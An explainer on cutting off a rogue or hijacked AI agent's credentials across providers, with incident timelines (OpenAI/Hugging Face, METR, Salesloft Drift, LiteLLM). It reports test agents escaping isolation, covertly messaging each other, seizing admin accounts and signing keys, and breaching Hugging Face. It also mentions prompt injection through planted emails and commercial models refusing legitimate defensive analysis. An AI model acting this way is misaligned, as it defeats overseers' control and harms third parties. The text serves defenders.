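# Revoking a Rogue or Hijacked AI Agent's Credentials Across Many Providers

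## What does an AI agent hold that a provider can cancel?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. It can answer mail, pay invoices, or write and run programs, and it depends on other companies' services for nearly all of this. Those services admit it because it presents a credential, which is data, such as a key or token, that a service accepts as proof of a right to access. Revoking a credential means declaring it invalid before it expires. Security staff have long done this when an employee leaves or a password leaks. It is difficult with agents because their access usually comes from several companies at once, and each company can cancel only what it issued or hosts.

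### How an agent gets to act

A program sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured request, for instance to search a mailbox for unpaid invoices. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the security check at each request, because that is where a plan turns into an action.

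The loop needs a model to call, accounts with the services that the tools reach, and a computer to run on. A provider is a company that sells or runs any of these. The operator is whoever sets the agent up and runs it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, observes that to the service receiving its requests, an agent is a client program much like any other. The service receives a request with a credential attached and has to decide whether to serve it.

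The model itself need not handle the credential, and *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recommends keeping keys out of the model's text altogether. But according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent-building frameworks steer developers towards storing keys unencrypted in the program's settings. If a separate vault instead holds the keys and attaches them to requests, the operator can cut the agent off at the vault without contacting any provider, as long as no key has ever left the vault.

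### The kinds of credential

The simplest credential is the API key, a long secret string that a program sends with every request to an API, the interface through which one program uses another. The service that accepts the key normally also issues it, when a customer requests one on an account page. Anyone who has the key can use it, and as Surapani and colleagues note, the service cannot tell the intended agent from a thief with a copy. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) therefore proposes keys that stay locked inside hardware, but most agents today use keys that can be copied.

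Customers largely choose how long an API key lasts. Anthropic's *Authentication*, a guide for customers of its Claude models, lists expiry options from three hours to "Never". Mistral AI, another model company, sets no limit on key lifetime by default, and under its *API key expiration policy*, a limit that an administrator turns on later does not apply to existing keys. Either the customer's administrator or the provider can cancel a key. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* lets a customer's security team delete keys by script. An Anthropic key that belongs to a customer's employee stops working when the customer removes that employee from its organisation, but an older type of key, tied only to a workspace, keeps working after its creator leaves.

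Many organisations give several agents the same key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures of 45.6% for organisations that run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% for those that treat agents as separate identities. Cancelling a shared key stops everything that uses it, which gives an operator a reason to hesitate. An agent may also hold several keys to the same model if the model is sold through more than one channel. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that its Claude Platform on AWS does not accept keys from Anthropic's own console or keys for Amazon Bedrock, another AWS service that sells models. An operator who cuts an agent off from Claude on one channel may therefore leave it a working key on another.

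Access tokens and refresh tokens come from OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. For example, a bookkeeper who wants an agent to read her calendar logs in at the calendar company and approves the request. The company then gives the agent an access token that works only for the calendar and only for a limited time. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) distinguishes the server that issues tokens from the servers that accept them. One company may run both, but other companies' services may also accept its tokens. A relying service is any service that accepts a credential, whether or not it issued that credential.

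Along with the access token, the agent often gets a refresh token, which it sends only to the issuer to obtain new access tokens as the old ones expire. If somebody revokes only the access token, the agent can use the refresh token to get another. OAuth has no rule on when refresh tokens expire, according to *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standard. Google's refresh tokens stop working after six months without use, or when the user or the user's organisation withdraws access, among other causes listed in Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026). The issuer can cancel both kinds of token, but Hardt allows access tokens to contain their own permissions and a signature, so a relying service can check one without asking the issuer and can go on accepting it after the issuer has cancelled it.

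Cloud companies, which rent out computers and storage, let a customer define roles. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a while, and a cloud role credential is the temporary credential that comes with it. At AWS, it lasts one hour by default and twelve at most. (AWS also issues long-term access keys, which do not expire.) An administrator can make a temporary credential useless by removing its permissions, because AWS checks them at every request, but the credential itself remains valid. AWS's manuals describe this differently. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that such credentials "cannot be revoked", while *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says that administrators can revoke them if they also change the permissions.

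The customer's administrator does this by clicking a button that attaches a new rule to the role. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* says the rule blocks every session that began before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. Everyone using the role loses access, including innocent colleagues. Anyone who takes on the role later is unaffected, so an agent that still has the right to take it on can do so again.

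A signing key works one level up. It is a secret with which its holder signs data, and others check the signature with a matching public key. Often the signed data is itself a token, and then whoever holds the signing key can manufacture credentials. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* shows how the chain runs:

1. The customer's identity provider, the system that vouches for its staff and software, signs a short statement identifying a particular program.
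2. Anthropic checks the signature against public keys that the customer has told it to trust.
3. Anthropic returns an access token for the model, which lasts an hour by default.

OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar exchange. Neither arrangement leaves a stored API key for a thief to copy. But cancelling the hour-long token achieves little when the program can fetch another. To cut off access, someone must withdraw the program's identity at the identity provider or tell the model company to stop trusting that provider's signatures.

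Organisations often generate their own signing keys and may use them for years. To cancel one, they must get everyone who trusts the matching public key to stop trusting it, which invalidates genuine signatures along with forged ones. After a supply-chain attack in May 2026, OpenAI replaced the certificates used to verify its desktop software. Mac users had until 12 June to update before the company revoked the old certificates, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack* reported.

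Some agents have no credentials of their own. An agent that operates a web browser uses the session of the person who logged in, and South considers it nearly impossible for a website to tell the agent from the person. Ending that session logs the person out too. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* also points to the one-time passwords that services send by email. An agent that can read a mailbox may therefore be able to get into other accounts that send their login codes there.

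### Rogue agents and hijacked agents

A hijacked agent is one that an outsider has taken over, or whose credential an outsider has taken. The outsider may have copied a key and be using it from elsewhere. An outsider can also hijack an agent without touching a credential. Surapani and colleagues describe attackers who plant instructions in an email, web page or document, which the agent then reads and carries out with its own valid access. In either case, the operator is a victim who wants the agent stopped and knows at least roughly what it can reach, so a responder can phone the operator to find out.

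A rogue agent takes actions that neither its operator nor its developer authorised, with no outsider steering it. The operator may not have noticed, and the affected companies may not know whom to contact. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify the model that had broken into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

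A stolen key and a misbehaving agent call for different remedies. Replacing a stolen key shuts the thief out and leaves the honest agent running, but replacing a rogue agent's key just gives that agent a new one. Replacement also doesn't stop an agent that is following instructions in a planted email, since nobody stole its key. A provider often can't tell at first which case it has, because it sees only a valid credential and some strange requests.

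### Revocation and its neighbours

Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and cancelling the old one. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed set of rules for agents' access to tools, recommends a period in which both keys work, so that nothing breaks during the changeover. This overlap suits routine maintenance, but in an emergency it lets whoever has the compromised key keep using it until the period ends. The proposal requires revocation to take effect immediately everywhere, and it adds an emergency switch that stops all agent access through an application.

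Suspension is a temporary, reversible block on a credential or account. In Anthropic's console, an administrator can undo the "Disable" button but not the "Delete" button. In most offices, a mistaken suspension wastes hours of work at worst, so people can reasonably order one on weaker evidence than they would want for a permanent step.

Closing an account removes every credential in it, along with everything else the customer kept there. South distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing its identity. If only the credentials are revoked, the identity may keep its registration and trust relationships, and someone can later issue it new credentials. Surapani and colleagues propose that organisations record each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that stopping an agent does not erase the evidence of what it did.

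Shutting down the machine stops the running program but leaves its keys valid, so a thief or a second copy of the agent can still use them from another computer. If providers revoke the keys but the machine stays on, the program continues to run and keeps all the data it has downloaded. Containment, which means stopping further harm rather than repairing past harm, will often require both.

### An office agent with six credentials

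In an invented example, a small building firm has an office agent that uses six credentials from five providers. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, enters them in the books and sends out signed purchase orders. It runs on a rented cloud computer and calls a model over the internet. It reads the firm's mail with an access token and a refresh token that the office manager approved. The books are in an online ledger under the outside accountant's account, and the accountant created the agent's API key. A certificate company certifies the key the agent uses to sign orders.

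| Credential | Provider | How long it lasts | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key for the model | Model company | No expiry date | Firm's administrator; model company |
| Access token for mail | Mail company | One hour | Office manager; firm's administrator; mail company |
| Refresh token for mail | Mail company | Until six months without use | Office manager; firm's administrator; mail company |
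| API key for the ledger | Ledger company | No expiry date | Accountant; ledger company |
| Cloud role credential | Cloud company | One hour, renewable | Firm's administrator, by removing its permissions; cloud company |
| Signing key for orders | Certificate company | Two years | Certificate company, by revoking the certificate |

No one listed in the last column can cancel all six items. The firm's administrator comes closest, with four, and can ask the certificate company to deal with the signing key, but has to contact the accountant about the ledger. The model company can stop this agent quickly if the program has no second model to fall back on, but that doesn't help if an outsider has copied the mail tokens, because reading mail doesn't require a model. If the ledger key is cancelled while the agent still has mail access, the agent may be able to read a login code for the ledger and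 get back in.

Even if all five companies were willing to help, each knows its customers by its own account numbers, so the ledger company could not act on a request to "stop the building firm's agent" until somebody matched the agent to the accountant's account and to one key within it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* advises operators to keep an inventory with the owner, provider, expiry and rotation path of every connection. A responder dealing with a hijacked agent can ask for that list, but when an agent goes rogue, the person who has the list may be asleep. Even a complete inventory of these six would omit any access that the agent has passed on to other agents, which is called delegation.

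Suppose the agent starts ordering materials that nobody wants on a Saturday night. The ledger company notices something odd, but the accountant is on a plane and the firm's administrator has been offline since Friday. How quickly and completely can anyone cut off all six credentials, and on whose authority?

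## How long has it taken to cut off access in real incidents?

In the incidents with usable dates, the main cut-off came between two days and three weeks after the first serious misuse. Cancelling the credentials took little of that time. For most of it, either nobody had noticed the misuse or the people who had noticed it saw no reason to act.

### Five stages at each provider

Cutting off an agent at one provider takes five stages, some of which may last only seconds:

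1. Somebody notices that an agent or a key is doing something it shouldn't.
2. Somebody traces the activity to a particular credential.
3. The finding reaches the issuer, the organisation that created the credential.
4. A person with the authority to cancel or suspend the credential decides to do so.
5. The issuer enforces the decision. This stage ends only when every relying service refuses the credential, and the wait for that is the propagation delay.

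The time each provider takes to cut off access is the sum of its five stages, and the agent is contained only when the slowest provider has finished. Suppose an outsider has copied the building firm's keys. The mail company cancels its tokens in forty minutes, but the ledger company needs two days to reach the accountant. The break-in then lasts two days, and a faster response from the mail company would not shorten it. It may last longer if the intruder uses the remaining access to get back into a service that had already shut them out.

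Not every company has to go through the first two stages. If the mail company notices the intruder and warns the ledger company, the ledger company can start at stage three or four. Otherwise, it has to discover the intruder itself.

### A clean-up that did not hold

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face has the most detailed public record. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well an AI can break into software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the internet and used other people's credentials to look for the answers on Hugging Face's systems. They were rogue agents, not hijacked ones. OpenAI had developed and operated them, and it ran both their models and their computers, so it could have stopped all of them on its own, whereas Hugging Face could only block their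 access to its own systems.

The evidence for these response times is largely OpenAI's own account, since most of the dates on its side come from its technical report. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the report's key findings. Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed how the models had behaved, but Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's investigation process was outside their scope.

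In May or earlier, agents began leaving each other messages on Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI's research network that supplied them with software packages. By 26 May they had used it to reach the internet, and an internal team saw some of this activity at around that time. On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, within 28 hours of the takeover. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server both as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run, and it continued.

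Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded and crashed the server. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised administrator account, and they opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July. They took the server offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the incident opened. Responders acted quickly once they decided to cut off access, but they made that decision eight days after the alert of 27 June.

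OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the public internet again, just under 47 hours after the rebuilt server had come online. Responders had removed the credentials the agents held and closed the known routes out, but they had not changed the agents themselves. The agents went back to similar tasks in much the same environment and found another way out. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the improvised message board or understand what the messages between agents meant. If they had, they might have kept the tests off for longer.

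### The weekend at Hugging Face

Two days later, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It checked that they allowed writing as well as reading, then posted them where other agents could pick them up. The table measures time from that discovery.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since agents found the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents find 14 working tokens | 0 |
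| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives up internal secrets | 18 h 57 min |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded agent action in the intrusion | 3 days 4 h 33 min |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 6 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI | 9 days 2 h 22 min |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs | 9 days 7 h 56 min |
| 20 July | The two companies link their investigations | 10 days |
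| 23 July | OpenAI reports the research model's family shut down | 13 days |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version it had missed | 19 days |

Hugging Face had issued the 14 tokens and could have cancelled them without asking anyone, if it had known they were exposed. Companies find such tokens with secret scanning, an automated search for exposed credentials. Nearly 19 hours passed before the agents obtained anything more valuable. Cancelling the tokens in that time would have locked the agents out of the accounts they were writing from, though they might soon have replaced them, since anyone can open a free account on the site. OpenAI gives no date for when the tokens stopped working.

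In the attack on Hugging Face, 57 hours and 36 minutes passed between the first leaked secret and the agents' last action. The agents posted working internal credentials on their message board 26 minutes after a Hugging Face server leaked its secrets. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 agent actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Those four and a half days shouldn't all be counted as Hugging Face's response time, because the agents spent most of the first two days on preparations elsewhere.

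Hugging Face's software connected several weak signals and detected a wider attack, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, but the alert was not marked critical, so the system did not page the on-call team straight away. The company said it lost valuable response time as a result, but the published accounts do not give a number of hours. 11 and 12 July fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

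The number of actions also made the agents harder to trace. Most of the actions failed, Fortune (2026) reported, but each one could leave evidence for responders to read. The agents had also split up and encoded the data they sent out. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), and investigators found the rest only after working out the encoding. Revoking only the secrets from the first search would have left the other three-quarters working.

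Some commercial AI models refused to help with this analysis because their safety filters classified it as an attack. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours work that it said usually takes days. It also began replacing secrets as a precaution, without waiting for proof that the agents had seen each one. This shortens the tracing stage but interrupts programs whose credentials were never stolen.

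Hugging Face could not end the intrusion by cancelling credentials one at a time. The agents had set up programs that came back when somebody deleted individual copies, and they held a signing key that could make new tokens. So the security team shut down the vulnerable dataset service and cut the agents' network access. The team could then replace passwords, tokens and keys, and rebuild part of the company's core systems, without the agents undoing the work.

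### Two investigations of one incident

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether the agent had reached OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual identity-related requests connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. The agents stayed active throughout, according to OpenAI's chronology. By 14:43 they had read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. At 15:59 they took full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one agent created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved its assigned task.

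Some of these agents used access that others had stolen. On 13 July, agents took the key that Artifactory used to sign its tokens and left material for using it in a readable part of the server's storage. Agents running on a different model found this material on 19 July and made themselves administrator credentials. Stopping the first group on 13 July would not have prevented this unless someone had also replaced the signing key.

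On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI's responders had found among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already rotated two of them, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction from OpenAI's talk at a security conference, has Hugging Face answering that the credentials were already revoked, which suggests all of them. In its later report, OpenAI says this of only two.

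The report came too late to protect Hugging Face, which had shut the agents out a week earlier. An earlier message from Hugging Face to OpenAI could have mattered more, because OpenAI was still running ExploitGym six days after the last recorded action in the Hugging Face intrusion. If Hugging Face had recognised the server's name on 13 July and called OpenAI, the agents might never have reached those 956 secrets. OpenAI's report does not give the date when Hugging Face's investigators came across the name, so it is unclear whether they could have called that early. OpenAI did receive the public announcement, but could not tell from it that the agents were its own.

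### Finding everything that was still running

In the first hours of 20 July, after the runs had been stopped, OpenAI's responders ended six programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. The account created at 16:48 on Sunday lasted until 00:55 on Monday, a little over eight hours. OpenAI also blocked new ExploitGym runs.

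Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had little traffic. This last shutdown came ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI owned the models and the machines and didn't need anybody's permission.

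The published record does not show when the agents' access ended outside OpenAI. In a 28 July update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident. The models used one account as a relay and staging point, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. OpenAI was notifying the services directly and was still finding a small number of such cases from other tests. It did not say when any of the four services cancelled the credentials. The agents also took over a rented machine at the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. Because containment depends on the slowest provider, the time to full containment cannot be determined from the published record.

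### Three weeks on a stolen key

In March 2026, an outsider stole an API key from METR, which tests AI models and often runs very large numbers of requests. A researcher had put a tool for managing agents on a cloud machine, and a fault in the tool silently turned off its login page. The outsider found the tool and asked the agent for its key (METR, 2026). For three weeks, the thief ran publicly available models on METR's account, using credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $1,200 an hour.

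METR gives several reasons for not noticing. Its staff were used to heavy usage and to strange error messages, many of them meaningless. The internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the model company rejected for exceeding the rate limit. The model company had donated the credits, so METR received no bill, and keys of this kind could not have a spending limit at the time. A limit would have cut off the thief at a fixed loss even if nobody was looking, but METR would have needed a high one to leave room for its legitimate work.

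Once staff realised that the extra usage did not belong to any test, they traced it to the researcher's machine. METR then revoked all of the researcher's access immediately, stopped and copied the machine, replaced every credential on it and told the model company. Cancelling the key alone would not have been enough, because the thief had installed their own login credential on the machine and could have used it to get back in. METR doesn't say how long the tracing took, but deciding to cancel the key and cancelling it seem to have caused no delay. The key was METR's own, so it didn't have to persuade another company to act.

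A smaller customer lost money faster. In February 2026, somebody misused a Google key belonging to three developers in Mexico and ran up about $82,000 in two days, or about $1,700 an hour, on an account that usually cost $180 a month, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. The details come from a post by one of the developers, who said Google had not offered to reduce the bill. A jump this large on such a small account is much easier to see than the one at METR, but it helps only if it triggers an alert or a limit.

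### When one theft exposes many customers

In all of these cases, someone could work out which keys were compromised. That is harder when attackers break into a company that stores credentials for hundreds of other companies.

Salesloft Drift, a chatbot for sales teams, held OAuth tokens that gave it access to its customers' sales records in Salesforce. Google's threat researchers found that attackers had used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. On 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access token and refresh token for Drift. None of the more than 700 organisations that may have been affected had to act for the Salesforce tokens to stop working, because all the tokens gave one application access to one service.

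The wholesale revocation did not cover every credential at risk, though. The attackers had searched the copied records for passwords and cloud keys, which the customers had to find and replace themselves. Google also discovered that the theft included tokens for a Drift email product. An attacker had used some of these on 9 August to read mail in a few Google accounts. Google had revoked them by 28 August, eight days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked and 19 days after their own first known use. It is unknown how the twelve days at Salesforce were divided between noticing, tracing and deciding.

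The theft through LiteLLM in March 2026 had no such central point. LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program call models from many companies in the same way, so machines that run it tend to hold keys for several of them. Attackers published poisoned versions that collected credentials from the computers that installed them. The public index that distributes the library withdrew those versions the same day, which protected people who had not installed them yet but did not disable keys that had already been stolen. Each victim had to discover the theft, list the keys on the machine and cancel them with each issuer. There is no known date by which all the victims had done this, and some may never have.

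The consultancy KPMG reports that a single AI key can be worth more than a rack of hijacked servers to criminals who used to take over computers to mine cryptocurrency, especially if the key has no spending cap.

A breach can also pass down a chain of companies. In April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel announced that attackers had reached it through another firm, Context AI. One of Vercel's customers was AI Stats, which runs a gateway to AI models and has customers of its own. AI Stats replaced its internal secrets after reading Vercel's bulletin of 19 April, and reported two days later that it had no evidence of access to its users' data. It did not replace the keys its customers managed, but its *Security Notice* (2026) recommends that they do so as a precaution. Each company in the chain could act only after the one above it disclosed the breach. AI Stats could only advise its customers,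 so any who missed the notice would have kept using their old keys.

### Where the time went

The table shows what is known about each stage. "Not needed" means the company trying to stop the misuse could cancel the credentials itself.

| Case | Notice | Trace | Tell the issuer | Decide | Enforce | First serious misuse to main cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first clean-up (26 June to 6 July) | Up to 28 hours | Unknown | Not needed | About 8 days | Hours, but agents got out again | About 9 days |
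| Hugging Face (11 to 13 July) | Unknown | Unknown | Not needed | Unknown | Unknown | 2 days 10 h |
| OpenAI, second response (8 to 29 July) | 11 days 12 h | 5 h 34 min, together with deciding | Hugging Face: within a day; four other services: unknown | See "Trace" | 10 more days for the last model version | 11 days 18 h |
| METR (March 2026) | Up to 3 weeks | Unknown | Not needed | Immediate | Unknown | About 3 weeks |
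| Salesloft Drift, Salesforce tokens (August 2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 12 days |
| LiteLLM (March 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vercel, secrets of AI Stats (April 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Within 2 days of the warning | Within 2 days of the warning | Unknown |

Noticing the problem was the longest stage at METR and in OpenAI's second response, where it took up all but a few hours of the time before the shutdown began. In OpenAI's first clean-up, the delay came from the decision. Hugging Face falls between the two, because its software had detected the attack but no one had yet judged the alert urgent. A slow technical system for cancelling credentials is not known to have caused most of the delay before the main cut-off in any of these cases.

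This sample is small and includes only incidents that somebody noticed and was willing to write about. It misses cases where a thief used a key so sparingly that the owner never found out, so the true time to notice is probably longer than these figures suggest. Six of the seven rows also have no usable figure for how long it took to tell the issuer, either because the company could cancel the credentials itself or because nobody published the date. That stage could be slow without these cases showing it.

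Even so, they suggest where a faster method of revocation would and wouldn't help. At METR, cancelling the key in one second instead of one hour would have saved about $1,200 out of $600,000. But during the second response at OpenAI, an hour mattered a great deal because the agents were taking new credentials all afternoon. Speed in the last stages matters most when responders face an agent that is still active and collecting access, and it helps little if nobody is watching.

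### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since tried to make this decision faster. Its monitors check the agents' reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying finding. For the most severe alerts, the system pages someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams then cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not answer.

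Under the new rule, responders need a reason to let a run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. If the rule had applied on 19 July and both half-hours had run to the end, the agents would have stopped by 13:03. This is more than four and a half hours before responders actually began, and an hour and 40 minutes before the agents had read the 956 secrets.

The rule is harder to apply to the alert of 27 June. The agents really were probing the network, but staff could attribute this to an authorised test in which agents were supposed to attack things. A strict reading of the rule would have required a pause. However, a tired responder on a Saturday might have filed the alert as a false alarm because the test was authorised, or the alert might not have counted as severe enough to page anyone. OpenAI says it is still writing the thresholds for escalation and deciding who may order a pause,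 so it isn't clear whether this alert would have led to one.

The rule also starts only when a monitor raises an alert. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, a response within an hour would have prevented the break-in. However, OpenAI was judging its own system and already knew what to look for.

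Such a rule is practical for OpenAI because a mistaken pause does little harm. Researchers lose some time and run the test again. METR accepted more disruption in May 2026, after a tip that hackers were targeting it. It switched off nearly all its public services, and its own staff's access to sensitive data, before it knew how far the attack had gone. The investigation found no sign that the attackers had reached any non-public data. Stopping everything would be harder for a hospital or a bank that relies on an agent, which is a reason to decide beforehand who may stop what. In December 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents and for authorisation in advance, according to Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

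A pause at OpenAI would not have cancelled the 14 tokens in the public dataset. They would have kept working for anyone else who found them until somebody told Hugging Face.

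## How do leaked keys get reported to the companies that issued them?

Anyone can come across a leaked key, but the finder rarely knows its owner or anybody at the company that issued it. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, runs the most developed reporting scheme. It searches the code its users publish for other companies' keys, identifies the issuer of each key it finds, and reports the key to that issuer. Some issuers have decided in advance how to respond to these reports.

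### From a public file to the issuer

Suppose someone at the building firm publishes part of the office agent's code on GitHub and forgets that the file contains the agent's key for its model. If the model company has joined the scheme, the process in GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* runs as follows:

1. On joining, the model company gives GitHub a name for each type of key, a search pattern that matches it, a test account and a web address for receiving alerts.
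2. GitHub searches public repositories, which are shared project folders, along with the comments and discussions attached to them. It also searches public packages on npm, an index of JavaScript software.
3. When some text matches the pattern, GitHub sends the company a signed message with the text itself, the type of key and usually the page where it appeared.
4. The company checks the signature against a public key that GitHub publishes.
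5. The company looks up the reported key. If the key is genuine, the company revokes it, warns the owner, or does both.

GitHub leaves it to the issuer to decide how to respond to a reported key, but advises treating every one as public and compromised. The issuer can also tell GitHub whether the match was a real key, and may identify it by a hash, a kind of fingerprint, to avoid sending the key again.

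The issuer needs the signature because anyone on the internet can send messages to the address that receives alerts. Without a signature, an impostor could flood the issuer with guessed keys, or report a real key with a false account of where it leaked. A valid signature shows that GitHub sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't show who published the key or why. A thief or an angry former employee could deliberately post a working key on GitHub, and the issuer would receive a validly signed alert.

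By 2021, when OpenAI, Adobe and RubyGems joined, GitHub had worked with 36 issuers and said the whole process took "just a few seconds". GitHub doesn't seem to have published a newer figure. The closest outside measurement is a 2023 test of a single key, described in Xebia's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*. AWS restricted the key 67 seconds after the tester put it on GitHub, and the first stranger used it 13 seconds after that. AWS also looks for leaks itself, so it is unclear whether its scan or GitHub's found the key.

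### Keys that a program can recognise

This reporting works only if a program can tell a key from other text. GitHub's tokens used to be strings of 40 characters, using only digits and the letters a to f, the same format as many file fingerprints. In 2021, GitHub introduced tokens that begin with a few fixed letters and an underscore, such as "ghp_", and expected this prefix alone to cut false alarms to 0.5%. The last six characters are a checksum, a value calculated from the rest of the token. A scanner can repeat the calculation to rule out nearly all the remaining lookalikes without contacting GitHub.

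Keys in GitHub's old format are still hard to identify by pattern. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about 10 million websites for keys to 14 services and tested whether they worked. A pattern that allowed for GitHub's old format produced 1.9 million candidates, of which 119 worked. For Telegram, whose tokens have a distinctive structure, 186 of 219 candidates worked.

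Prefixes help less when companies share them. DeepSeek's keys and OpenAI's older ones both start with "sk-", so a scanner that misidentifies the issuer may send a working key to the wrong company. To avoid such errors, many scanners require a space or punctuation mark on either side of a key, or the issuer's name nearby. Semgrep's *Secrets Story* (2025) describes keys that these rules miss. Semgrep, which sells its own scanner, found hundreds of working keys on GitHub, including one accidentally pasted into the middle of a word. GitHub's scanner missed OpenAI keys with other characters attached, even though newer OpenAI keys contain a fixed string that would have identified them.

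### Revoke, warn or restrict

Issuers respond quite differently to the same kind of alert. Anthropic revokes the key and tells the user, according to GitHub. Buildkite, a service for building and testing software, also revokes the key automatically and emails its owner and the administrators of the owner's organisation. Vercel does much the same, and its *Introducing new token formats and secret scanning* says the company added prefixes to its keys at the same time.

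Unkey, which manages API keys for other companies, checks that the reported key is real and emails the owner, but leaves the key working. Unkey's *GitHub Secret Scanning* says this is to keep customers' live systems running, though the page's opening summary misleadingly mentions "automatic revocation". GitHub has not pushed its partners towards either policy. When the email company Resend joined in 2026, GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* said that Resend would take appropriate action, such as revoking a key or notifying administrators.

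Unkey's worry is fair. If a shop's website depends on a key, revoking it at noon on a Saturday closes the shop, perhaps before any attacker has found the leak. But a warning protects the owner only if they read it and act. The building firm's administrator, offline since Friday, would not see Unkey's email until Monday.

AWS restricts an exposed key without disabling it. It attaches a quarantine policy to the key's user, blocking certain actions that an intruder might use to create resources or reach data. The policy still permits a long list of damaging actions, as The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* points out. AWS then opens a support case and notifies the customer by email and on a dashboard.

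AWS designed the quarantine policy as a stopgap until the customer replaces the key, but many customers never do. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) examined 7,590 users whose leaked keys still worked. AWS had quarantined 929 of them, or 12%. Of those, 112 had a version of the policy that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so the owners had ignored the warning for more than two years.

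Customers can decide in advance how to handle a leaked key. The UK Ministry of Justice's *IAM Exposed Credential Detection and Response* describes a program that responds to AWS's alert immediately, without waiting for staff. When any customer creates a key, the issuer could similarly ask whether to cancel it as soon as a leak is reported or contact the customer first. The customer is better placed to make this choice because the issuer generally doesn't know which keys a live system depends on.

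### Cancelling somebody else's key

GitHub goes further with its own tokens and lets anyone who finds one revoke it. GitHub's *Credential Revocation API to revoke exposed PATs is now generally available* (2025) announced the service for personal access tokens, which programs use to act for a GitHub user. In March 2026, GitHub extended it to tokens that users grant to outside applications, including refresh tokens (GitHub, 2026).

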